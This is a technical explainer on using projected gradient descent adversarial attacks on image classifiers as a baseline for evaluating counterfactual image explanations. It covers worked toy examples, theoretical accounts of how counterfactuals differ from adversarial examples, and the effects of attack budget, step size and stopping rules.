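# Projected gradient descent as an adversarial baseline for counterfactual image explanations

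## Counterfactual image explanations and the PGD attack

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". A counterfactual image explanation is a version of a picture with a small edit that changes the classifier's prediction and that a person can see and interpret. A viewer can compare it with the original, called the factual image, to learn something about what the classifier relied on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also edits a picture until the prediction changes, but it comes from research on attacking classifiers, and against an ordinary classifier it usually produces faint noise from which a viewer learns nothing. PGD is therefore a useful baseline for counterfactual methods, since an explanation should offer something the attack does not.

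### What a counterfactual image is for

The usual reference for counterfactual explanations is Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a paper on automated decisions and European data protection law. In its opening example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it at £45,000. The applicant can use that statement to contest the decision or to do better next time, without understanding the model. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model would have returned a different score if certain inputs had taken other values and all the rest had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which they describe with a phrase from philosophy, the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different.

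For images, a counterfactual explanation takes the form of a picture. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, imagine a photo booth whose system rejects a customer's ID photos. The customer could see what to fix by looking at a version of the photo that the system would accept, instead of trying again at random.

Developers, by contrast, use such pictures to find faults in classifiers. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the example of a portrait that a classifier labels "blond". One edit changes the prediction to "non-blond" by darkening the hair, another by adding a beard. Darker hair is the change one would hope for, but the beard suggests that the classifier has learned a feature that merely correlates with hair colour in its training photographs. Wang, Che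 and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, found a similar fault in a video classifier. Their counterfactual videos for the class "kicking" showed no kicks, only people stepping backwards, and many of the training clips turned out to show one person kicking while another moves back to dodge.

### Validity, closeness, sparsity and realism

A counterfactual image is valid if the classifier assigns it to the target class, the label the edit is meant to produce. Researchers report validity as the flip rate (FR), the share of edited images that are valid. If the target class is "non-blond" and the classifier gives that label to 97 of 100 edited portraits, the flip rate is 97%.

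Validity alone is cheap. A photograph of some other, dark-haired person is also "non-blond", but it differs from the factual image in so many ways that nobody could tell which of them mattered. Hence the demand for closeness, often under the name of proximity. Wachter and colleagues build it into the search, which looks for the edited input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

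where $x$ is the original input, $f(x')$ the model's output, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance. The search raises the weight $\lambda$ until the output is near enough to the desired one.

Sparsity means that few features change, and it can conflict with closeness. Wachter and colleagues observe that squared Euclidean distance favours tiny changes spread over all variables, whereas a sum of absolute differences tends to leave most variables unchanged. For images, the relevant features are those a person would name. Bender and colleagues give the example of a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". They consider it better to change the mouth clearly than to change a combination of unrelated pixels faintly for the same effect, even if the faint change is smaller overall.

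Finally, realism requires that the edited image could pass for a picture of the same kind as the original. One reason, as Jeanneret and colleagues point out, is that if an edit introduces an odd artefact, one cannot tell whether the prediction changed because of what the edit depicts or because the image no longer resembles anything in the training data. Bender and colleagues sensibly caution that a poor-looking image that correctly exposes the features the classifier uses is worth more than a beautiful one that does not.

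### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to change a classifier's prediction without changing the image's correct label. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a weak pattern to a photograph of a panda from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This changed the class that the network GoogLeNet assigned to the image. The pattern moved each colour value by only 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the result, in which the network classifies the altered image as a gibbon, though a human viewer still sees a panda.

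In practice, the two examples differ because people can see the darker hair in the portrait, but nobody comparing the two pandas could say what makes the classifier label the second one a gibbon. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) makes the same distinction, reserving the term "counterfactual" for changes that humans can comprehend.

A norm measures the overall size of an alteration to an image as a single number. Work on PGD mostly uses two norms. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any one colour value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. The ε-ball around a factual image is the set of all images whose difference from it has norm at most ε, where ε is the attack's budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows every colour value to move up or down at the same time, each by up to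 eight of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image.

### Targeted PGD step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only the gradient of the classifier's loss. Their version is untargeted, so it raises the loss for the correct label and accepts any wrong label that results. A counterfactual explanation needs a particular label, so the matching attack lowers the loss for that label instead. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an early iterative attack of this type, which targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability and can make the network classify a dog as an airplane.

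In the notation of Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, who use the targeted attack to generate counterfactuals, one step reads

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y'))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y'$ the target class, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the projection onto the ε-ball. *Stop Walking in Circles!* (2025) sets out the simplest form of the attack, which starts at the factual image and keeps the step size constant. Each step runs as follows.

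1. The attacker passes the current image through the classifier and computes the loss for the target class. This is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that class, so it falls as the probability rises.
2. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients when a network is trained, yields the derivative of this loss with respect to every colour value in the image. The weights of the classifier stay fixed.
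3. Every colour value moves by α in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the sign of the derivative counts, so a value with slight influence on the prediction moves as far as one with great influence.
4. Any value that now lies more than ε from its original returns to the limit. This is the projection, and for the l∞ norm it amounts to clipping each change to the interval from −ε to ε.
5. Any value below 0 or above 1 returns to that bound, so that the result is still a valid image. An original value of 0.99 can therefore rise by only 0.01, whatever the budget.
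6. The attacker checks the prediction and either stops or begins the next round.

Attacks differ in when they stop. The attack in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) ends as soon as the predicted class differs from the original one. This rule is enough when there are only two classes, but with more, a targeted attack has to continue until the model predicts the target class. Other attacks run a fixed number of steps regardless of the prediction, which can carry the image well past the point where the label changes.

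The starting point varies too. Mądry and colleagues run the attack many times from random points inside the ball. In their experiments on small images of digits and objects, the runs ended at different images with very similar losses, even across 100,000 restarts. They take this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

### A three-pixel example

A small example shows what the budget does. The factual image has three grey pixels, each with value 0.5. The classifier multiplies them by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the products and a bias of −0.9, and predicts the target class if the total is above zero. The total for this image is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.9 = −0.15, so the classifier assigns it to the other class.

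The attack lowers the loss for the target class by raising this score. It increases the first and third pixels, which have positive weights, and decreases the second, which has a negative weight. With a step size of 0.02, each full step adds 0.02 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.07 to the score.

| Step | Pixels, ε = 0.05 | Score | Pixels, ε = 0.04 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.15 |
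| 1 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.52 | −0.08 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.52 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.54 | −0.01 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.54 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.55 | +0.025 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.54 | −0.01 |

The third step would move each pixel 0.06 from its original value. With a budget of 0.05, the projection pulls the pixels back to a distance of 0.05, where the score is +0.025, so the label still flips. With a budget of 0.04, the projection undoes the third step and every later one, so the score stays at −0.01 however long the attack runs.

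The smallest budget that works is 0.15/3.5, or about 0.043. Below it, no image in the ball has the target label. Goodfellow and colleagues note that for a linear classifier such as this one, no change within the same l∞ limit moves the score further than the sign step. This is not guaranteed for a deep network, so when PGD fails there, the ball may contain no target-class images or the search may have missed them.

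The example also suggests why attacks on real images can be so faint. The attack can add at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights to the score, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by this effect, in which many changes too small to notice add up to one large change in the output. If the toy image had 300 pixels, with the same three weights repeated a hundred times and the same starting score, a budget of 0.00043 would be enough, far less than one step of an 8-bit image.

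### The l2 version, and attacks without a budget

For the l2 norm both the step and the projection change. As *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) sets out, the attack divides the gradient by its own l2 norm instead of taking signs, so that influential pixels move further than the rest. If the accumulated change δ then exceeds the budget, the projection shrinks all of it by the same factor:

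$$\delta \leftarrow \epsilon \cdot \frac{\delta}{\max\{\epsilon, \|\delta\|_2\}}$$

In the three-pixel case, the shortest l2 change that reaches the border has length 0.065. It moves the pixels by 0.057, −0.029 and 0.014, with most of the movement on the pixel of weight 2. An l2 budget of 0.05 raises the score to at most −0.035, which is not enough to flip the label, although an l∞ budget of 0.05 is. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm is also given.

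For an image with $p$ colour values, the l2 norm of a change is at most $\sqrt{p}$ times its l∞ norm. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 3/255 gives an l2 norm of about 4.6. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses an l∞ budget of 3/255 and an l2 budget of 5, which is close to that norm. But only the l2 budget allows 25 colour values to change from 0 to 1.

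Some researchers drop the budget. Jeanneret and colleagues run PGD "without any bound" for 50 steps and rely on a distance penalty in the loss to keep the result near the factual image. An attacker can also use masked PGD, which changes only the pixels that a mask selects. This is the relevant variant for counterfactual methods that make local edits.

### What the baseline is for

Plain gradient search on pixels is an obvious way to look for a counterfactual image, but it tends to fail for the reason the panda illustrates. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) describes standard gradient methods as prone to producing adversarial examples and, like most recent work, uses a generative model. Diffusion models have become the usual choice.

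A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. It can turn pure noise, or a photograph with added noise, into an image like those in its training data. Counterfactual methods use diffusion models because they filter out the fine noise of an attack and favour realistic-looking changes.

An explanation method can be built on the attack itself. Jeanneret and colleagues use a diffusion model to noise and denoise the image before each pass through the classifier, and run PGD through the whole chain. A second stage then restores the regions that did not need to change. PGD alone already flips labels, so comparing its results with theirs would show what the diffusion filter and the restoration contribute.

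However, Wang and colleagues report that diffusion methods often still produce noisy, meaningless changes when guided by classifiers that were not trained to resist attacks. Bender and colleagues argue that even a realistic-looking minimal edit may be adversarial, because classifiers respond erratically to small changes among realistic images too. A method's edits can therefore pass every numerical test and still explain no more than PGD's do.

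To address this suspicion, researchers run PGD as a baseline on the same factual images, with the same classifier and target classes, and check what the counterfactual method adds beyond changing the label. Wang and colleagues did this with video clips. On a classifier of facial emotions, PGD reached a flip rate of 1.00 and their own method 0.99, so validity gave no reason to prefer their method's explanations. On a classifier of human actions, they describe PGD's changes as "noisy and meaningless", while their method produced a physically plausible movement.

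A flip rate can mislead in the same way even without an attack. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a method for explaining deepfake detectors, normally uses a map of the detector's evidence to focus its edits. Without that restriction, it flipped the detector's decision in 100% of cases, but the edits were broad and no longer showed what the detector had responded to.

Other scores need the same check. *MaskDiME* (2026), a diffusion method, reports flip rate together with FID for realism, S3 for similarity to the factual image, and COUT for how early the prediction changes as the edited pixels are inserted. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that adversarial examples can also score well on distance and realism. This is expected, since an almost unchanged photograph is both close to the original and realistic.

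## Theory: when a counterfactual and an adversarial example are the same thing

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a portrait "blond", and a PGD attack with an l∞ budget of 2/255 changes the prediction to "non-blond". The edit is too faint to see, and the person in the picture is still blond. Few people would accept the result as an explanation, but it is hard to say what disqualifies it, because the search for a counterfactual explanation uses almost the same mathematics. Theorists disagree about how the two differ, and this example is useful for testing their answers.

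### The two objectives side by side

The search that Wachter and colleagues propose and the search that targeted PGD carries out are, respectively,

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

$$\min_{x'}\;L(f(x'),y')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon$$

The squared error in the counterfactual objective serves the same purpose as the loss $L$ in the adversarial one, and the optimisation is similar. Wachter and colleagues use Adam, a standard gradient method for training networks. They run it from several random starting points and keep the best result, and they consider the choice of optimiser relatively unimportant.

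The counterfactual search penalizes distance, so of two edits that reach the desired output equally well, the nearer one scores better. PGD only limits distance to ε, so within the ball a larger edit is no worse than a smaller one. But an attacker can lower ε until the attack only just succeeds, which happens at about 0.043 in the three-pixel example. The result is then the closest target-class image in the l∞ norm. PGD at its smallest successful ε therefore solves the counterfactual problem, provided that the search finds the optimum.

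Neither formula contains the true label of the edited image, or any term for what a person can see.

Wachter and colleagues themselves call DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, "a counterfactual by a different name". They have reservations about distance and realism.

On distance, they object that most attacks lack the sparsity a good explanation needs. They recommend summing the absolute changes, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature usually varies in the data. The three-pixel example shows how much the choice of distance matters. If all three pixels vary equally in the data, the smallest changes that bring the score to the border are as follows.

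| Distance | Pixel 1 (weight 2) | Pixel 2 (weight −1) | Pixel 3 (weight 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | +0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| l2 norm | +0.057 | −0.029 | +0.014 |
| l∞ norm | +0.043 | −0.043 | +0.043 |

They suspect that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual should describe a world that is both close to the actual one and possible, and these images may fail the second condition.

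Counterfactuals for tabular data can also be impossible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then looked for input changes that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the counterfactual for one student changed the grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6. When they adjusted the distance for the spread of each feature, the counterfactual had a believable grade-point average of 3.5 and a lower exam score. They had no comparable remedy for images, and wrote that counterfactuals could not reliably explain image classifications without further research.

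By their account, the blond portrait is a counterfactual, but one found with an unsuitable distance measure and possibly describing an impossible world. Recent papers on images disagree about such cases. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) accepts in principle any image that changes the classification as a counterfactual and judges its quality by its closeness to the original, which would make the portrait an excellent explanation. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) treats an edit that moves an image outside the data distribution as an adversarial example, and adds that a counterfactual change must not be too subtle. *Counter-DECEIVR* excludes a method that optimises pixels directly from its comparison, because limiting the size of the change encourages plausibility only indirectly.

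### Browne and Swift: the meaning of what changes

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reservations. They write both searches as the same problem, minimising $d(x,x')$ subject to $f(x')=y'\neq y$, and argue that changing $d$ changes the solution but not the kind of problem.

They cite the one-pixel attack against the point about distance. Su and colleagues changed a single pixel per image, and in most cases this made a network choose a wrong class. Such an edit is as sparse as possible, and a viewer can see which pixel changed, but it explains nothing. It is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that sparsity is sufficient.

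Their answer on possible worlds is weaker. They point out that adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed, so such images can occur in the world. But Wachter and colleagues were concerned with resemblance to the training data, which a printed adversarial image can lack.

Browne and Swift attribute the difference to semantics, meaning the relation between the changed numbers and concepts that people have. A loan applicant knows what income is, but nobody has a comparable idea of how red a particular pixel should be. On this view, the blond portrait is a genuine counterfactual. It is true that the label would have been "non-blond" if these 150,528 colour values had each been slightly different, but nobody can use that information.

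They suggest searching over a network's hidden neurons instead, if researchers can find out what those neurons represent. In their invented example, a network labels an image "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". They concede that researchers are still some way from knowing what hidden neurons represent. Earlier research had found a neuron that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no discernible meaning.

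There is a difficulty with this account when the input is a picture. An edit that visibly darkens the hair also consists of nothing but changed pixel values, so the meaning cannot belong to the input variables one by one. It has to belong to what the changes depict together. Goldwasser and Hooker make practical use of this. A generative model $\mathcal{G}$ turns a short code $z$ into an image, and they apply gradient steps to the code:

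$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(\mathcal{G}(z))$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is still gradient ascent on the classifier's output, but every step now has to pass through a model that has learned what pictures look like.

The change of variables helps, but *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) warns that ordinary gradient search over such codes does not guarantee results on the data manifold, the set of inputs that resemble real data. An attack called NAE (for "natural adversarial example") also searches over codes, so this technique alone does not distinguish an explanation from an attack.

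### Freiesleben: the true label and proximity

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two concepts differ by definition, regardless of the algorithm used to generate the images, because a model can have counterfactuals without having adversarial examples. He imagines a perfect classifier, one that gives the correct label to every image that has one. Starting from a handwritten 3, a search can still find a similar-looking 9 that the classifier labels "9", and this image is a counterfactual. The classifier has no adversarial examples, however, because it never mislabels an image.

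His formal framework builds both concepts from simpler ones.

- An alternative to $x$ is any input $x'$ with $f(x')\neq f(x)$. It is an ε-alternative if also $d(x',x)<\epsilon$.
- A counterfactual to $x$ is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from $x$.
- An input is misclassified if $f(x')\neq y_{x',\text{true}}$, where $y_{x',\text{true}}$ is its true label, usually the judgement of human experts.
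- An adversarial to $x$ is an ε-alternative that is misclassified.

A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form that a human can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial.

The model must therefore misclassify an adversarial example, but it may classify a counterfactual correctly or incorrectly. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original image, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Attackers sometimes prefer more distant examples because they transfer better to other models.

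Freiesleben uses a loan decision to show why a counterfactual should be close to the original input. If the counterfactual changes more than necessary and also switches the applicant's gender from female to male, the applicant would naturally take gender for a cause, even though it has no effect on the prediction. PGD with a larger budget than it needs can mislead in the same way, because its sign steps also change pixels that barely affect the score. Freiesleben nevertheless considers proximity less essential to a counterfactual than misclassification is to an adversarial example, because an alternative that is not quite the closest may still explain something, while an input that the classifier labels correctly is not an attack.

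The blond portrait is an adversarial example under these definitions, because the true label is "blond" and the prediction is not. If no closer image changes the label, it is also a counterfactual. So the categories overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, an attack that overshoots the decision boundary produces an adversarial example that is not a counterfactual. Later summaries tend to lose this detail. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes his adversarial examples as a subset of counterfactual explanations.

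If $d$ measures pixel distance, a portrait with visibly darker hair is only an alternative, not a counterfactual, because an invisible adversarial edit is much closer to the original. Freiesleben considers it promising to measure distance between features in a late layer of the network instead, but doubts this would be enough. Such features can respond to several unrelated things. Two almost identical images should also be close under any sensible distance, so the search would still find the invisible edit. He thinks part of the problem is that the model has not learned the concepts people use to tell objects apart.

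So if the portrait is not an explanation, it is because a human cannot understand the presentation, which is close to what Browne and Swift claim. Freiesleben agrees that the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is semantic, but denies that it depends on whether the input features have meaning. In his example, a loan applicant gets the loan by falsely reporting two more pets than she has. The edit is an attack even though "number of pets" is an intelligible feature.

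The true label is also a flawed criterion because experts may disagree about it, and an unrealistic image may have no true label, so the definition of an adversarial would not apply. PGD never checks the perturbed image's true label, and Freiesleben says that attacks on image classifiers cause misclassification more or less by accident. He suggests defining an adversarial as a small change to causally irrelevant features that alters the prediction, but he is unsure whether causal models are the right way to describe pixels.

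His definition excludes some meaningless edits, a case he does not discuss but which matters for a baseline. Suppose the classifier had wrongly labelled a dark-haired person "blond" and PGD invisibly changed the prediction to "non-blond". The edit would still be meaningless, but the prediction would now be correct, so by his definition the image is not an adversarial example. If a two-class classifier is right on 95% of the factual images, this applies to every successful attack on the other 5%.

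Altmeyer and colleagues make a more practical distinction. While training a classifier, they run a single gradient search for counterfactuals. They treat its unfinished results as adversarial examples, and a result as a mature explanation once the predicted probability of the target class reaches a set threshold. This changes little for the portrait, because a few more PGD steps could raise the probability without making the edit easier to see.

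### When the methods give the same answer

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares the outputs of Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual method, using l2 distance, with those of two adversarial attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's C&W. The paper's proofs assume a linear score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, which can also locally approximate a neural network. The sign of the score determines the label, and $s$ is the counterfactual's target score.

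The weight $\lambda$ now multiplies the distance instead of the prediction error. For an input with a negative score, the changes δ that the methods make are

$$\delta_{\text{counterfactual}}=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\,w,\qquad \delta_{\text{C\&W}}=c\,w,\qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}}=-\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

where $c$ is a setting of the C&W attack. All three changes point in the direction of $w$, so they can differ only in length. If the target score is zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and $\lambda$ approaches zero, the counterfactual approaches the DeepFool solution. C&W gives the same result with $c=-f(x)/\|w\|_2^2$.

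The conditions printed in the paper are slightly different and need correcting. The paper gives an "optimal" weight of $\lambda^*=\|w\|_2^2/(\|w\|_2^2-1)$, but the derivation in its appendix omits a factor of $1/\lambda$. With that factor restored, any positive $\lambda$ leaves the score short of its target. In the three-pixel example, $\lambda^*$ is about 1.24 and the score stops at −0.029, so the label does not flip. C&W matches the counterfactual only for a target score of $s=0$, although the paper claims it can also do so for other target scores. The C&W loss is zero as soon as the label changes, so minimizing it does not push the image beyond the border.

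The study does not include PGD among its attacks, but the same algebra applies to PGD with an l2 budget. On a linear two-class model, its steps also follow $w$, and with the smallest successful budget (0.065 in the three-pixel case) it ends at the same point. PGD with an l∞ budget ends at a different point, as the table of distances above shows.

For settings that do not match, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the solutions. For the counterfactual and C&W it is

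$$\|x_{\text{CF}}-x_{\text{C\&W}}\|_p\le\left\|\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lambda+\|w\|_2^2}\Big)(s-f(x))-cI\right\|_p\|w\|_p$$

and the bound for DeepFool has $-f(x)/\|w\|_2^2$ in place of $c$. It suggests that the solutions are more alike for inputs near the decision border and for models with small gradients. It can also be very loose. In the l2 norm, with at least two features, the right-hand side is never smaller than $|(s-f(x))/\lambda-c|\cdot\|w\|_2$, which grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, although that is exactly where the solutions can coincide.

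C-CHVAE and NAE both search over the codes of a generative model, C-CHVAE to find counterfactuals and NAE to find adversarial examples. Their objectives are identical if they use the same generator and encoder and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed. Their outputs are then at most $L(r_C+r_{\text{NAE}})$ apart, where $r_C$ and $r_{\text{NAE}}$ are the distances the two searches moved from the original code and $L$ is an upper bound on how much the generator stretches distances.

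### The data, and how far the results carry over to images

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on tabular data, not images. They used 5,000 artificial two-dimensional points and three real data sets: Adult (48,842 people, to predict whether their income exceeds $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 criminal defendants, with bail decisions) and German Credit (1,000 loan applications). The classifiers were logistic regression and a neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 units.

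Every bound held in every test. This was guaranteed for logistic regression, because the model is linear and the theorem applies directly. The rank correlations are more informative. They measure how similarly a counterfactual and an attack on the same input rank the features by the change made to each, and a value of 1 means the rankings are identical. The average correlations for the neural networks follow.

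| Attack | COMPAS, gradient counterfactual | COMPAS, C-CHVAE | Adult, gradient counterfactual | Adult, C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

A gradient counterfactual resembles a gradient attack more than it resembles NAE, so the type of search evidently matters more than its purpose. The values of 0.98 and 1.00 are less impressive than they look because NAE and C-CHVAE used the same generative model.

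The algebra for linear models holds for any number of features, including pixels, and reasonably explains why plain gradient search on an image gives something like an attack. But the experiments allow every feature to change and omit the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended to avoid this result. They therefore show that the methods agree when one of the proposed differences is removed.

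Other parts of the study do not transfer well. One of its measures counts a counterfactual and an attack as equivalent if their root-mean-square difference per feature is below 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, on data scaled from 0 to 1. Any two PGD images made from one photograph with an l∞ budget of 2/255 differ by at most 0.016 per colour value, so they would count as equivalent whatever their patterns. The bound for generative models has a similar problem. The usual estimate of $L$ multiplies one factor per layer, so it already reaches 10,000 for a four-layer network with 100 units per layer and weights up to 0.1. Pawelczyk and colleagues checked this bound using linear encoders and decoders.

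Agreement between the methods also means something different for tabular data than for images. An applicant can understand a change in income or working hours whichever algorithm proposed it. For the blond portrait, agreement only implies that the gradient counterfactual would be as uninterpretable as the attack.

Freiesleben offers a plausible reason for the contrast. Training photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and photographs of different classes are usually far apart. The nearest image with another label is therefore likely to lie where the classifier has seen no data and is unreliable. Tables have fewer features with simpler dependencies, and a sparse change often leaves those dependencies intact. We cannot predict from this argument, or from the experiments on tables, how closely a diffusion model's edits would resemble PGD's.

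### What a PGD baseline measures under each theory

If any close image with the target label is a good counterfactual, then PGD is a competing method, and a diffusion method that needs a larger edit for the same flip rate is worse than PGD. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, but a comparison that reports only flip rate and pixel distance implies it.

In Freiesleben's framework, the smallest successful attack budget shows how far another method's edits are from minimal, because a successful attack at budget ε proves that the nearest counterfactual in that norm is no more than ε away. His other criterion, misclassification, requires people to label the edited images, and a flip rate does not replace those labels. Even with them, counting unchanged true labels would not separate attacks from explanations. The edit that gives a blond person a beard flips the prediction without changing the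 true label, just as the invisible edit does, yet a developer most needs to see the beard edit. Freiesleben accepts that misclassified counterfactuals are desirable for finding faults.

Browne and Swift's criterion is whether a person can name the change, and no score in the shared objective measures this. PGD can therefore serve as a control for the scores. If PGD does as well as an explanation method on some score, that score cannot be detecting meaning. But outperforming PGD on a score does not show that the score detects meaning, since a method can beat it on realism with an edit from which a viewer still learns nothing.

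The work of Pawelczyk and colleagues suggests running PGD and the explanation method on the same photograph and correlating their pixel changes. A high correlation would be a reason to suspect that the method is essentially an adversarial attack. A low correlation is harder to interpret because two PGD runs from different starting points may also disagree, so one would first have to measure how well such runs correlate.

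## Attack measurements: what epsilon, step size and iteration count do to the baseline

In the three-pixel example, the label flipped only because the attack took a third step. Two steps of 0.02 would not have changed the label, whatever the perturbation budget. The same can happen with real photographs, so a PGD baseline that looks weak may have run for too few steps.

### How far a pixel can move

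If PGD starts at the factual image and takes $T$ sign steps of size $\alpha$, no colour value can end up further from its original than

$$\min(\epsilon,\;T\alpha)$$

Projection limits the change to any pixel to ε, and the steps limit it to the number of steps times the step size α, which is the distance covered if every step goes the same way. The same bounds apply to the l2 norm of the whole change if ε is an l2 budget and α is the l2 length of each step. Ten steps of 1/255 under a budget of 32/255 can therefore change a pixel by at most 10/255, and a larger ε would make no difference.

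Published settings sometimes use too few steps to cover the budget. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tests budgets of up to 0.30 on handwritten digits with 20 steps of 0.01, which cover only 0.20. The attack starts at a random point in the ball, so some pixel values begin closer to the intended limit, while others begin displaced in the opposite direction. With a budget of 0.30, if the gradient keeps its sign and no pixel reaches black or white, the average displacement in the intended direction is 0.167, compared with 0.20 when starting from the factual image.

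*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) stud
ied classifiers that read the bubbles on ballots. It ran PGD for 20 steps of 0.00155 with ε = 0.031, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all 20 steps move it in the same direction. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) set the step size to ε/4. At that size, 20 steps could cover five times ε, so a pixel can reach the limit even if the gradient changes direction along the way.

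Too small a step can even make PGD weaker than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single sign step of size ε. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes such a case on tabular security data, with ten steps of 0.01. Those steps cover at most 0.10, so PGD cannot reach the edge of the ball when ε is larger than that. At ε = 0.30, FGSM still moves the full 0.30. The paper instead says that the projection keeps PGD from reaching the edge when ε is small. This cannot be right, because the projection puts a value that overshoots exactly on the edge. The paper's remedy, a step size of ε divided by the number of steps, lets PGD reach the edge, but only if no step goes the wrong way.

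### The linear case at image size

Suppose a linear classifier for 224 by 224 colour photographs has 150,528 weights, one per colour value, with a mean absolute value of 0.001. An l∞ budget of 8/255 can then shift the score by

$$\frac{8}{255}\times 150{,}528\times 0.001\approx 4.7$$

In a two-class model with the usual logistic output, a logit shift of 4.7 raises the probability of the target class from 0.9% to 50%. If the attack takes only two steps of 1/255, the shift is 1.2, whatever the budget.

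The choice of norm matters as much as the size of epsilon. If all the weights have the same absolute value, an l2 attack needs a budget of 12.2 to produce the same shift. An l2 budget of 0.5, which is common for much smaller images, moves the score by only 0.19.

This calculation ignores the limits on pixel values. A white pixel cannot get brighter, for example, so it can move in only one direction. The calculation also ignores that a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, and that later steps may partly undo earlier ones. With more than two classes, the target's score also has to exceed every other class's score, including any that the attack raises unintentionally.

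Real linear classifiers need not be this fragile either. Mahmood and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine on 2,000-pixel grey images of clearly filled or empty bubbles. It kept its prediction on all 1,000 test images up to a budget of 32/255, and on 13.8% of them at 64/255. The effect of the number of pixels depends on the size of the weights and the factual image's distance from the border.

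### Starting, stopping and saving

Many PGD attacks begin by adding random noise between −ε and ε to every colour value, as Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) do in *CosPGD*. The noise helps the search explore the ball, but it makes a counterfactual baseline look unnecessarily bad. At 8/255, noise on a 224 by 224 photograph has an l2 norm of about 7 before the first step, and none of this change is related to the target class. It is better to start at the factual image and add random starts only if the attack fails.

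The stopping rule affects distance similarly. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, an attack that flips the label on its first step and stops there changes no value by more than 2/255. If it continues for 20 steps, many values will probably end at or near 8/255. The flip rate is the same, but the edit is up to four times as large.

Durgule used small networks that classify pictures of clothing and recorded when the label first changed for 3,000 images per model. This timing separated the more robust models from the less robust ones better than the loss curves did. A baseline could usefully report this timing too, since any movement after the label changes is unnecessary for validity.

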